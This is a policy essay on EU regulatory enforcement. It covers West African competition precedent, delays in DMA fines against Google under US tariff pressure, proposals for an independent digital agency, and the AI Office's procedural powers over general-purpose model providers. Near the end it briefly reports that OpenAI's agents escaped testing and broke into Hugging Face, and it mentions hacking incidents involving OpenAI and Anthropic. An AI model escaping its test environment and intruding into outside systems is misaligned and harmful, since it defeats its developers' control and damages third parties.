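The commission also started slowly. Almost three years after the investigation began, its first case had not reached a hearing.

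### Why the results were weak

The evidence for WAEMU is much better than for the other two authorities, so any explanation has to rely mainly on the West African evidence. Dashes in the table mark missing figures.

| | WAEMU | COMESA | CARICOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | The Commission investigates and decides; national authorities cannot decide | Staff investigate and a committee of the board decides | One panel investigates and another decides |
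| Staff | Five on competition in the 2020 study | — | — |
| Money | Just under €600,000 for competition | Merger fees, shared with member states | — |
| Decisions | 12 final decisions in 49 cases by the end of 2020 | — | First case still awaiting a hearing in November 2012 |
| Court | WAEMU Court of Justice, with three competition rulings by 2020 | COMESA Court of Justice | Caribbean Court of Justice, which can review investigations as well as rulings |

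WAEMU investigated few cases because it lacked resources. Its five officials opened three or four a year, which UNCTAD considered fairly satisfactory for a department of that size. But a lack of resources cannot explain why 14 finished cases were waiting for a decision. Sawadogo's figures suggest that the commissioners could decide cases faster without many more staff. However, his average may include simple clearances as well as contested cases, and he was describing his own department's progress.

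The queue formed because eight commissioners with many other duties had to approve every decision together. A full-time panel inside the Commission or a separate tribunal could probably have cleared the finished cases, so the queue does not show that investigators should never judge. With only 12 final decisions, many of them about governments, there is too little evidence to tell whether the Commission was biased against the firms it accused.

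Exclusive competence made both shortages worse. When the Commission had no time for a case, nobody else could decide it. The EU could end its monopoly in 2004 because its member states already had working authorities. Most WAEMU states did not, so a treaty change alone would have handed cases to bodies that lacked independence, money or experience. But as long as those bodies could not decide cases, governments had little reason to strengthen them.

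## Political pressure and the case for independent EU agencies

Complainants in West Africa took their cases to a regional commission because governments could influence the national authorities. In the EU, the supranational body itself comes under political pressure. The European Commission proposes the EU's laws, negotiates its trade agreements and enforces its digital rules against companies that are mostly American. The officials who prepare a fine for Google therefore work for the same institution as those who ask Washington for lower tariffs.

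Under both the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission investigates, charges and decides, much as it does in competition cases. The DMA regulates "gatekeepers", large companies that control services such as search engines and app stores. Only the Commission can impose sanctions under it, and a fine can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. The DSA covers illegal content and the wider risks that online platforms create. The Commission supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU and can fine them up to 6% of turnover.

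### Delayed decisions in 2025 and 2026

In March 2024 the Commission opened DMA investigations into Apple, Meta and Google. The DMA sets a 12-month target for such cases. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. Zenner and Koomen (2026) write in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* that the Commission had delayed both decisions after American tariff threats. But the decisions came only about a month after the target date, so they could also have been late for ordinary reasons.

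In *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, Bertuzzi recalls 2025 media reports that Trade Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič had lobbied to postpone an antitrust sanction against Google because he feared for a fragile trade truce with the United States. The Commission still fined Google €2.95 billion that September over its advertising business, and President Trump threatened new tariffs in response, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

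The DMA case about Google Search took much longer. The Commission sent Google its preliminary findings in 2025, and the press expected a fine in March 2026, but none came. Zenner and Koomen state as fact that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen personally ordered the delay of a fine that officials had already prepared. Their source is a press release from campaign groups reacting to news reports. According to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *EU verschiebt Google-Strafe aus Rücksicht auf Trump* (2026), the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported on 8 July, citing senior EU officials, that von der Leyen was holding back the fine to avoid provoking Trump during a NATO summit in Ankara.

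The European Commission fined Google on 23 July, 28 months after opening the investigation. Its decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), finds that Google Search ranks the company's own services, such as flight booking and price comparison, more favourably than competing ones. The Commission fined Google €460 million for this and, separately, €430 million for restricting how app developers tell customers about cheaper offers outside its app store.

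The Commission denies that politics affected the timing. In May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said there was "absolutely no political blocking" and that the Commission adopts a decision once the case is technically ready and the evidence is strong enough (Report, 2026, *ЕК отвергает политический аспект в деле против Google, но решение затягивается*, in Russian). He added that the Commission cared more about serious commitments from companies than about fines. A senior official later told The Guardian that the date had nothing to do with tariffs (Kirkwood, 2026, *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*).

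Some of the evidence fits this account. By July Google had begun testing changes to its search results, and The Indian Express' *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine* reports that the Commission described them as substantial progress. Months of negotiation could have produced both the changes and the delay. But negotiation would not explain why the Commission waited until a NATO summit ended, if Handelsblatt's unnamed officials were right that it did. None of these reports claims that political pressure reduced the fine or changed the finding against Google.

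The day after the fine, Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* reports that he also promised the penalties would be "entirely reversed". The investigation had apparently not begun four months later, when a column supporting him, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging him to open it formally. On 25 November the US proposed tariffs of up to 15% on EU goods, but the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that they are a response to excess manufacturing capacity, not to the digital rules.

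### Too little enforcement, or too much

Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, makes the fullest case for moving enforcement out of the Commission in its policy brief *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (March 2026). The brief concedes that there was not yet any evidence that the Commission had wrongly enforced any of the three digital laws. When it was published, the Commission had made only three infringement decisions under the DMA and DSA, and no court had reviewed them.

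Weak enforcement is also hard to detect, because outsiders rarely know enough about a company to say that the Commission should have opened a case. Bruegel gives one example that outsiders could check. In August 2025 the social network X sent the Commission a risk assessment of its platform that did not mention that people might use X's AI model, Grok, to make sexualised fake images of children. In January 2026 Grok's sexualised images flooded the site. But this shows mainly that X had assessed its risks badly, since the Commission could have missed the gap for reasons other than politics.

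Bruegel therefore relies on evidence from elsewhere that politics distorts enforcement. In one study of American banks, regulators were 44.7% less likely to act against banks that lobbied them. Another found that competition authorities challenged mergers less often when the buyer had lobbied beforehand. These are correlations in a different political system, but they make the concern plausible.

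Pressure could also make the Commission too strict. European companies and governments want less dependence on American technology, and a fine on an American competitor may please them whether or not the evidence supports it. The DMA's aim of "fairness" and the AI Act's concept of systemic risk are both vague enough for this pressure to influence decisions. Bruegel found that the Commission's press documents on digital policy used the words "protect European" an average of four times a year between 2000 and 2019, and 48 times a year between 2020 and 2025. The count doesn't show that decisions were biased, because an official can write about protecting European consumers and still decide every case correctly.

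### Bruegel's game

Bruegel uses a simple game to explain why a threat might work on the Commission but fail against an agency. The EU chooses whether to enforce its rules against an American company, and the United States chooses whether to impose a tariff. Enforcement gives the EU a benefit *B* and the US a loss *L*. A tariff starts a trade war, in which the EU loses *D* and the US loses *d*. Bruegel assumes that *B* is larger than *L* and that *D* is larger than *B*, so the EU loses more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement. The table adds example numbers: *B* = 4, *L* = 3, *D* = 10 and *d* = 6.

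| | US imposes a tariff | US imposes no tariff |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU: *B* − *D* = −6; US: −*L* − *d* = −9 | EU: *B* = 4; US: −*L* = −3 |
| EU does not enforce | EU: −*D* = −10; US: −*d* = −6 | EU: 0; US: 0 |

If neither side can commit in advance, the EU enforces and the US does nothing. Enforcing leaves the EU 4 points better off whatever the US does, and a tariff leaves the US 6 points worse off whatever the EU does.

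Suppose instead that the US convinces the EU that it will answer any enforcement with a tariff, even at its own expense. The EU now gets −6 if it enforces and 0 if it doesn't, so it stops enforcing. The US ends up with 0 instead of −3 and never has to impose the tariff.

If an independent agency enforces the rules and the Commission cannot stop it, the bottom row of the table no longer applies. The US can then choose only between −9 with a tariff and −3 without one, so it no longer gains anything by imposing the tariff. Bruegel compares this with Britain, where the US State Department threatened retaliation in January 2026 after the communications regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X. The British government does not control Ofcom's investigations, so it could not have given the US what it wanted.

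The argument is weakest if the US retaliates anyway, because the EU then gets −6, which is worse than the 0 it would have had by giving in. Bruegel expects the US to abandon a tariff that hurts it and achieves nothing. That may take time, and with these numbers the EU needs a year and a half of undisturbed enforcement to make up for each year of tariffs. An agency makes the EU's commitment believable because it does not weigh those losses, but European exporters would still bear them.

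The argument also assumes that tariffs hurt the government that imposes them. A president who likes tariffs for their revenue, or because his voters like them, may see no loss. He would then impose them whatever the EU did, and the Commission would gain nothing by holding back. In July 2026 the US was already taxing European goods on other grounds. Within a day of announcing duties of at least 10% on about 60 trading partners over forced labour, it threatened the EU with more tariffs over Google.

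The Google case only partly fits the game. The Commission had full discretion and faced an explicit threat of tariffs, yet it still imposed the fine. Perhaps it doubted the threat, or valued its reputation more than the game allows. If the reports of a delay are true, it also made a partial concession, which the game cannot represent because its only options are enforcing and not enforcing.

### Pressure on the lawmakers

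Even if threats could not sway an agency, the EU could still change the law it enforces. In July 2021 the Commission suspended work on an EU-wide digital levy under American pressure. In 2024 it removed sovereignty requirements from a planned certification scheme for cloud services after the US threatened to exclude European companies from government contracts. Bruegel cites both episodes as evidence that the Commission yields to threats. But the Commission was drafting rules in both cases, so an independent enforcer would not have changed the outcome.

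American officials and politicians have kept pressing for changes to the rules themselves. In November 2025 the US asked for concessions on digital regulation in return for lower tariffs on steel, which Teresa Ribera, the Commission's vice-president responsible for competition, called blackmail. In July 2026 members of Congress urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). That November, when EU leaders discussed reviving the digital levy, the State Department said it opposed the plan (InfoCom, *Οι ΗΠΑ αντιτίθενται στον ψηφιακό φόρο που συζητά η ΕΕ*, 2026).

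In the game, this restores the bottom row of the table, since the EU can again choose not to enforce by repealing the rule. That is harder than delaying a fine, which the Commission's president could do with one instruction and without anyone outside the Commission knowing. Amending the DMA requires a Commission proposal and the agreement of both the Parliament and the Council, and the companies' rivals can campaign against it. An agency would therefore make giving in slower and more public. But any concession would also be larger, because a weaker law would help every company it covers rather than one company for a few months.

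Both detailed agency proposals also leave designation, the decision about which companies or models face the strictest duties, to the Commission. For AI, a foreign government that could not stop an investigation might still press the Commission not to classify a model as a systemic risk.

### How the EU's financial bodies divide the work

The EU already has agencies that fine private companies. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises credit rating agencies, among others. When it suspects a breach, its executive director appoints an independent investigating officer who must not have been involved in supervising the company. The officer hears the company and sends the findings to ESMA's Board of Supervisors. The board, made up of the heads of the national regulators, decides whether there was a breach and sets any fine. The officer has no vote. A company can appeal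 to a Board of Appeal that ESMA shares with the EU's banking and insurance authorities, and then to the EU courts.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has a permanent investigating unit. Its officers must not have supervised the bank they are investigating during the previous two years, and they take no part in the deliberations on the case. They submit a proposal to the ECB's Supervisory Board, which drafts the decision, and the draft takes effect unless the Governing Council objects. The bank can ask an Administrative Board of Review to review the decision, but the ECB does not have to follow that board's opinion.

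The Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU established in 2024, will directly supervise 40 large financial groups. Its Executive Board of a chair and five independent full-time members will decide on breaches and fines. Unlike the members of ESMA's board, they do not run national regulators, so they should be less inclined to protect companies from their own countries. The Commission proposes candidates for chair, the Parliament examines them and the Council appoints one. The Council can remove the chair only for serious misconduct or inability to do the job. Supervised firms pay AMLA fees based on their size and risk, which makes it harder for politicians to punish the agency by cutting its budget.

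The fines so far have been modest. ESMA fined the rating agency Fitch €5.1 million in 2019 and Moody's €3.7 million in 2021, both over conflicts of interest. In 2018 it fined five Nordic banks €495,000 each for issuing credit ratings without authorisation. The Board of Appeal agreed that the banks had broken the rules but found that they had not been negligent, and rejected the fines. The ECB fined the French bank Crédit Agricole €4.3 million in 2018 for breaking rules on capital. Two years later the General Court upheld the finding but annulled the fine, because the ECB had not explained how it arrived at the amount. AMLA has not yet supervised anyone directly and should be fully operational in 2028.

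These cases show that an EU body can separate its investigators from its decision-makers, and that a review board can catch mistakes before a case reaches court. They are much weaker evidence that such a body can resist pressure from foreign governments. Fitch and Moody's are American companies, but fines of €4 million or €5 million gave the US government little reason to retaliate with trade measures.

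### The Meroni doctrine

Before the EU could give an independent agency the Commission's powers, it would have to satisfy the Meroni doctrine, the case law that limits how much discretion the EU may delegate to an agency. Meroni was an Italian steel company that objected to charges under a scheme for sharing the cost of scrap metal. The High Authority, a predecessor of the Commission, had let two outside bodies run the scheme. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled for the company, holding that the High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive tasks under its own supervision, but not choices that amounted to making policy.

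Read strictly, this doctrine would prevent an agency from deciding any case that required much judgement. The Court relaxed it in 2014. An EU regulation had allowed ESMA to ban short selling (bets that a share price will fall) when it threatened financial stability. The United Kingdom, then a member state, argued that this gave the agency too much discretion. The Court disagreed because ESMA could act only in specified circumstances, such as a cross-border threat that national authorities had not dealt with adequately, and because judges could review its actions. Agencies may therefore use some discretion if the law sets objective conditions for it.

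The doctrine still has force. In a 2024 case about the closure of a failing Spanish bank, the Court held that an EU agency's plan became binding only when the Commission endorsed the plan's discretionary parts. Marta Simoncini, a legal scholar whom Zenner and Koomen cite, raises a different objection, that judges have in effect approved a constitutional change that the member states never chose democratically.

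Bruegel sorts the Commission's digital powers by how much discretion they involve. Gathering information, auditing companies and identifying breaches are technical enough to delegate, and so are fines if the law sets clear criteria. Designation involves more policy, so the Commission would keep it. Competition cases are different because the treaty itself gives them to the Commission.

Bruegel considers the legal risk fairly low for the AI Act. It treats the act mainly as product regulation, in which the enforcer checks whether a provider has met set standards. That description fits a case about missing documentation better than one about a disputed risk assessment, and Bruegel acknowledges in a note that the duty to reduce systemic risk may leave the enforcer some discretion. Lawmakers could limit that discretion by writing exact tests into the law, but the tests would soon be out of date.

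### Three proposed agencies

| | Laws the agency would enforce | Staff | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruegel | DSA | 200–250 | Commission staff who now enforce the DSA |
| Zenner and Koomen | DSA, DMA, AI Act (including general-purpose models) and some cross-border data cases | 450–500 | An existing agency that runs EU health and digital programmes |
| CERRE | Possibly the DSA, DMA and AI Act rules on general-purpose models | — | A new EU regulator working with merged national ones |

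Bruegel would move enforcement of the DSA out of the Commission first, because the law's links to free speech attract the most political pressure, both from Washington and from inside the EU. In January 2026, for example, Poland's president vetoed the national law that would have implemented it, warning of "administrative censorship". Bruegel would leave the DMA with the Commission for now, because officials use the same knowledge in competition cases. Two separate enforcers might also bring separate cases against a company for the same conduct.

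Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, propose creating a single Digital Enforcement Agency during the EU's 2028–2034 budget period. Each stage of a case would have a deadline, and a missed deadline could eventually lead a Board of Appeal to set a completion date. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, calls its version a European Digital Agency and models it on the ECB's joint supervision of banks with national authorities. Zenner and Koomen point out that several of CERRE's members are companies the agency would regulate.

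Both detailed proposals base their staff estimates on AMLA, which expects to employ slightly more than 400 people for 40 financial groups, or about ten per group. Bruegel applies that ratio to the 21 largest platforms and search engines. Zenner and Koomen apply it separately to four areas of work: 70 staff for gatekeepers, 180 for online safety, 140 for AI models and data, and 80 for threats to democracy. Many companies appear in several areas, so the total of 470 comes to about twenty people for each of the 20 to 24 companies.

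These estimates are rough. Only half of AMLA's staff will directly supervise firms, and AMLA has not yet shown that this is enough even for banks. There is also no obvious reason why checking a frontier model should take as many people as checking a bank for money laundering. Zenner and Koomen expect about 350 people to come from the Commission's enforcement units, but that figure is based on planned posts, some of which may not be filled yet.

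### What an agency would lose, and what it would keep

Bruegel's main objection to an AI agency is also that it would move AI specialists out of the Commission. These specialists help write the Commission's proposals for new AI laws, and the rules are still changing. The first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no provisions on general-purpose models; lawmakers added these provisions after the release of ChatGPT. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the act before all of it had taken effect. If the specialists left, the Commission would have to draft further changes without them, and the agency might have little influence on the result.

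Zenner and Koomen reply that the AI rules will be more settled by the time their agency starts work. They also want it to publish regular assessments of new risks for lawmakers. They doubt that keeping everyone in the Commission has helped much, since the teams for AI, platforms and gatekeepers have struggled to coordinate on problems such as deepfakes. Bruegel's objection still seems stronger for frontier AI, where two years of enforcement may not be enough to settle what a good risk assessment looks like. The AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2029 whether an agency is needed.

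Legal independence may also protect an agency less than it appears to. Research cited by Bruegel found that, across 30 countries, formally independent competition authorities had better reputations for the quality of their work. But another study found that independence improved enforcement only when governments actually gave up control. In the US, the Supreme Court removed the job protection of the FTC's commissioners after 90 years. In the EU, lawmakers could weaken an agency's protections by amending the regulation that created it.

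The Commission has resisted transferring its powers to independent bodies, and some governments are reluctant too. Ireland hosts most of the large American platforms and wants to keep its role in supervising them, while Germany defends the powers of its federal and state authorities. In 2025, ministers from 13 member states discussed a single digital regulator, which suggests that support may be growing.

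A fully independent agency would still both investigate companies and judge them. Under Zenner and Koomen's plan, the agency's executive board would make the final decision, and Bruegel's agency would also decide the cases it investigated. Independence would protect those decisions from trade negotiators, but not from the bias of investigators who are convinced of their own case. It might even make that bias worse, because the College of Commissioners has many other responsibilities, whereas the leaders of an enforcement agency may feel that their reputation depends on finding breaches.

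The EU could reduce this risk by copying ESMA's and the ECB's rules for keeping investigators out of the decision. A Robert Schuman Foundation plan goes further, but only for competition law. The Commission's competition department would keep investigating, and a separate authority would decide cases such as difficult mergers. That would be split enforcement, and Zenner and Koomen note that it would require a treaty change.

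## The EU AI Office: one body for the most capable models

The European Union already enforces its rules for frontier AI through a single body. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate, charge and fine providers of general-purpose models, and the AI Act does not bar investigators from taking part in the decision. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. The Office is part of the Commission's administration and has none of the independence of the agencies that Bruegel and others have proposed.

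Only part of the AI Act works this way. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, describes a "hybrid enforcement model" in which the Commission and the member states share the work. National authorities supervise most AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, while the Commission is responsible for the models themselves.

### From monitoring to a fine

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" over the duties of model providers and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 88*, an annotated copy of the law from a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission. Any reference to the Office in the Act is therefore a reference to the Commission, and a developer faces the same body at every step.

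| Article | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 89 | Monitoring developers and receiving complaints | AI Office |
| 90 | Responding to an alert from the Scientific Panel | AI Office, within two weeks |
| 91 | Requesting information | Commission, sometimes after a dialogue between the AI Office and the developer |
| 92 | Testing a model | Commission, or outside experts it appoints |
| 93 | Requesting measures, up to a recall of the model | Commission, sometimes after a dialogue |
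| 93 | Making a developer's commitments binding | Commission, by formal decision |
| 101 | Imposing a fine | Commission, by formal decision |

The Act does not specify which of the Commission's steps the Commissioners must take themselves. Officials can handle routine ones, and the AI Office sends the requests for information. The Commissioners together adopt decisions as serious as a fine, as they do in competition cases. Officials could in theory request a model's withdrawal from the market, but if the model belonged to a large American company, the Commissioners would almost certainly want to decide.

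Cases can start in several ways. Under Article 89, a company that builds a product on another firm's model can complain about that firm, and the Commission must hear the complainant before closing any resulting proceedings. Members of the public have a weaker position. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. The Future of Life Institute suggests a person might instead complain to a national authority, which can ask the Commission to use its powers, but nobody has tested this route. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

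The Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, can also send an alert under Article 90 if at least a simple majority of its members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission may then appoint panel members, without an open selection, to test the model. An expert could therefore vote for the alert and then gather the evidence on whether it was justified. The procedural rules require the Commission to consider an expert's ties to developers and earlier evaluation work for the Commission, but they do not mention a vote for the alert.

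For such tests, the Commission can demand far more than a normal user's access. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists access to the model's weights and to the infrastructure that hosts it, and permits any level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of what the testers do. This stops the developer from learning the test questions and preparing its next model for them, but it also leaves the developer without its own record if it later wants to dispute the result.

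Article 93 oddly sets fewer conditions for the most drastic measures. The Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. In the European Commission's consolidated text, no such condition applies to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". Court review is also uncertain. EU courts review acts that have binding legal effects, and the Commission might argue that a "request" has none until a fine follows. If that argument succeeded, a developer would have to defy the request before a judge could examine it.

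The Commission can fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. It has five years from the breach to do so, and each investigative step restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding any time spent in court. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply, so the Commission cannot yet fine anyone for shortcomings in those models.

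### Fewer safeguards than in a competition case

The same regulation sets out how a developer can defend itself. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, after a committee of member states gave a favourable opinion, and it has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| | Competition case | AI Act case |
|---|---|---|
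| Written reply to the charge | Yes | Yes, up to 50 pages plus evidence, within a deadline of at least 21 days |
| Oral hearing | If the firm asks for one | No provision |
| Hearing Officer | Yes, mainly for procedure | No provision |
| Access to the file | After the statement of objections | After the preliminary findings, with full documents only for outside lawyers and experts |
| National authorities comment on the draft decision | Yes, through the Advisory Committee | No provision |
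| Court's power over the fine | Can cancel, reduce or increase it | Can cancel, reduce or increase it |

A developer charged under the AI Act gets neither the Hearing Officer nor the oral hearing available in competition cases, safeguards that competition lawyers already found inadequate. If the AI Office refuses the developer a document or a longer deadline, the developer has to argue with the AI Office and then go to court.

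A hearing would be particularly useful in a dispute over a model evaluation. Suppose the Commission's testers find that a model will help a user break into a computer network. The developer replies that the testers used an unrealistic set-up and that its safeguards would have stopped a real customer. Questioning the testers in front of someone who did not commission their work would be a good way to settle this. Under the present rules, the developer can only describe the flaws in writing to the department that ordered the test.

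The developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see every document in the file without redactions, including confidential material from other companies, if they do not pass it on. But the developer's own engineers, who know the model best, see only redacted versions. The internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel stay closed to everyone. The rules do not make clear whether a report by the Commission's own testers counts as internal, and if it does, a developer might never learn about a test that its model passed.

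Article 94 adds a few general rights borrowed from EU product safety law. As quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, it refers to Article 18 of the 2019 market surveillance regulation, which requires an authority to give exact reasons for a measure. The authority must also hear the company first, with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

The AI rules give the Commission the most power in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach. For interim measures in competition cases, the damage must also be irreparable.

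This order could be the Commission's most useful tool against a dangerous model, because a full case may take longer than the model stays in use. But the order is open to legal challenge, because the power appears in the implementing regulation and not in Articles 91, 93 or 101 of the Act. The Act authorises the Commission to use such a regulation only to settle "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for fining proceedings. If the Commission blocked a developer's flagship model, the developer would probably argue that the Commission had given itself a new power.

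### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler was well placed to know, as a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported on 26 August that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote about the Commission's action. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places the post on that weekend.

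Sources also disagree about whether the companies had to answer. Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", and TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, using the same phrase. In competition law, a "simple request" is one that a firm may ignore, though it risks a fine for a misleading answer. A firm must answer a request that the Commission makes by formal decision. Mondaq explains that the AI Act uses these two categories for AI systems that the Office supervises.

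For models there is only one category of request. Under Article 91 the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for, and Article 101 permits a fine for failing to do so. The requests were therefore binding despite their title. A company fined for ignoring one could still have argued in court that the title misled it, and the court might well have reduced the fine.

More than 30 companies received requests. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Virkkunen said in October that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data. Her breakdown suggests that the total covers both groups, although Mondaq gives it for the copyright questions alone. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The safety questions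 covered the protection of models, independent testing and monitoring after release. The companies in the copyright group had not taken part in the Office's informal dialogues with providers.

Virkkunen convened the Scientific Panel on 9 October and confirmed that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the summer's incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). KultureGeek also reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November.

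Some news outlets called this an investigation, but in early December the Commission had not yet opened the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expected, and it might not do so until January. Opening them would start the procedure that can end in a fine, but it would add little to the Commission's powers of investigation, which it can use beforehand.

### Speaking as accuser before ruling as judge

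Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some experts think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect once a model escapes and affects the EU market. In the official's view, this happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

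That interpretation may be right. The duties for models with systemic risk include assessing risks that arise from their development, and a company can hardly wait until release to assess those. But the official gave it before the companies had replied. If the case goes ahead, the Commission will have to rule on an argument that one of its officials has already rejected in public.

Other statements have been blunter. In September a spokesman said it was high time for providers to put their affairs in order and get a grip on their most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A prosecutor can say such things without harm because somebody else decides the case, but when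 the institution that says them also decides, a developer can use them in its appeal.

Virkkunen's job also involves promoting competitors of the companies that her officials investigate. In the interview that TVN24 reported, she said the most important task was to develop European models faster, so that Europe does not depend on American and Chinese ones. There is no sign that this dual role has influenced a request or a finding, but the US government will be able to cite it easily.

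### Forty people for about ten companies

According to Agence Europe, the AI Office had 140 staff in the months before enforcement began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. There are about ten companies in the safety group, so the office had about four safety staff per company. The EU's anti-money laundering authority plans for about ten staff per financial group. The comparison is crude, but it gives an idea of how thin the AI Office's coverage is.

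The Office can buy or borrow expertise. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the European Commission invited bids for outside technical help with AI safety, including one contract for evaluating agents. The EU's cybersecurity agency also assists, and Anthropic offered that agency access to its Mythos model. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments in which to test models and has been in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about this. Until those environments are ready, its judgement will depend heavily on tests the developers run or commission. Virkkunen acknowledged that evaluation is becoming harder as models improve, and said the Commission had sent companies guidelines on how outside evaluators should assess them.

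The AI Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, has expanded the Office's responsibilities to include AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, should fall into the first group. Much of this extra work is still to come, because the duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

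The amendments also let the Office interview people and inspect company premises when it investigates these AI systems, according to Mondaq. The articles on models contain no power to inspect premises. The Office could thus inspect a developer's offices when investigating a chatbot, but to investigate the underlying model, it would have to rely on written requests and access to the model.

If the Office has no time for a case, nobody else can take it, because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power. The West African monopoly had the same drawback, but it is less serious in Europe because there are few frontier developers, and few national authorities could evaluate a frontier model anyway. National authorities can ask the Commission to act but cannot require it to.

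### How the Code of Practice changes the work

Because the Act's duties are vague, the Commission relies on a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how a developer can meet them. Most of the relevant providers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The signatories include OpenAI and Anthropic.

For signatories, the Commission has promised to focus on whether they follow the Code. Officials can then check whether a developer took the steps it agreed to, rather than debate what counts as an adequate risk assessment. Like a block exemption in competition law, the Code lets companies adjust their practices without asking for a ruling. It offers less protection, however, because following a code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, as the Future of Life Institute points out. The Commission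 must still take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

The European Commission lists the documents that providers should submit through its secure platform. The Act requires notifications of new models with systemic risk and reports of serious incidents, and the Code adds a safety framework for each company and reports on its models. Someone has to read all of these, and a model report is useful only if the reader can tell when it leaves something out.

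A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the threshold for systemic risk, which the Act presumes to be 10^25 computing operations in training. This differs from the notification system that overwhelmed the Commission in the 1960s, because the developer does not have to wait for permission and filing gives it no immunity from fines. Companies therefore have no reason to file more than the rules demand. If the Commission leaves a notification unread, the product is not delayed, but the Commission may miss a warning.

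In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find that the Act devotes little attention to people misusing AI agents, while the Code requires extensive precautions against it. Much of the protection against misuse therefore comes from a voluntary document. If a developer refused to sign the Code, or left it after a dispute, the Commission would have to derive the same duties from the much shorter text of the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that broad discretion for providers, and industry's part in setting standards, could weaken the limits on agents.

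### When to use the formal powers

The Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This suits a small office, and developers may admit more in an informal meeting than in a reply that could lead to a fine. Mätzler, who saw the first year from the providers' side, describes the approach before August 2026 as very cooperative.

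But dialogue leaves the law as vague as it was. Outsiders don't learn what the Commission considers an adequate risk assessment, and no court can correct its view. If a first decision takes as long as the average competition case, and the appeal takes as long as Intel's first appeal, a case opened in 2027 would reach judgment in about 2037, or later if the Commission waits for a perfect case.

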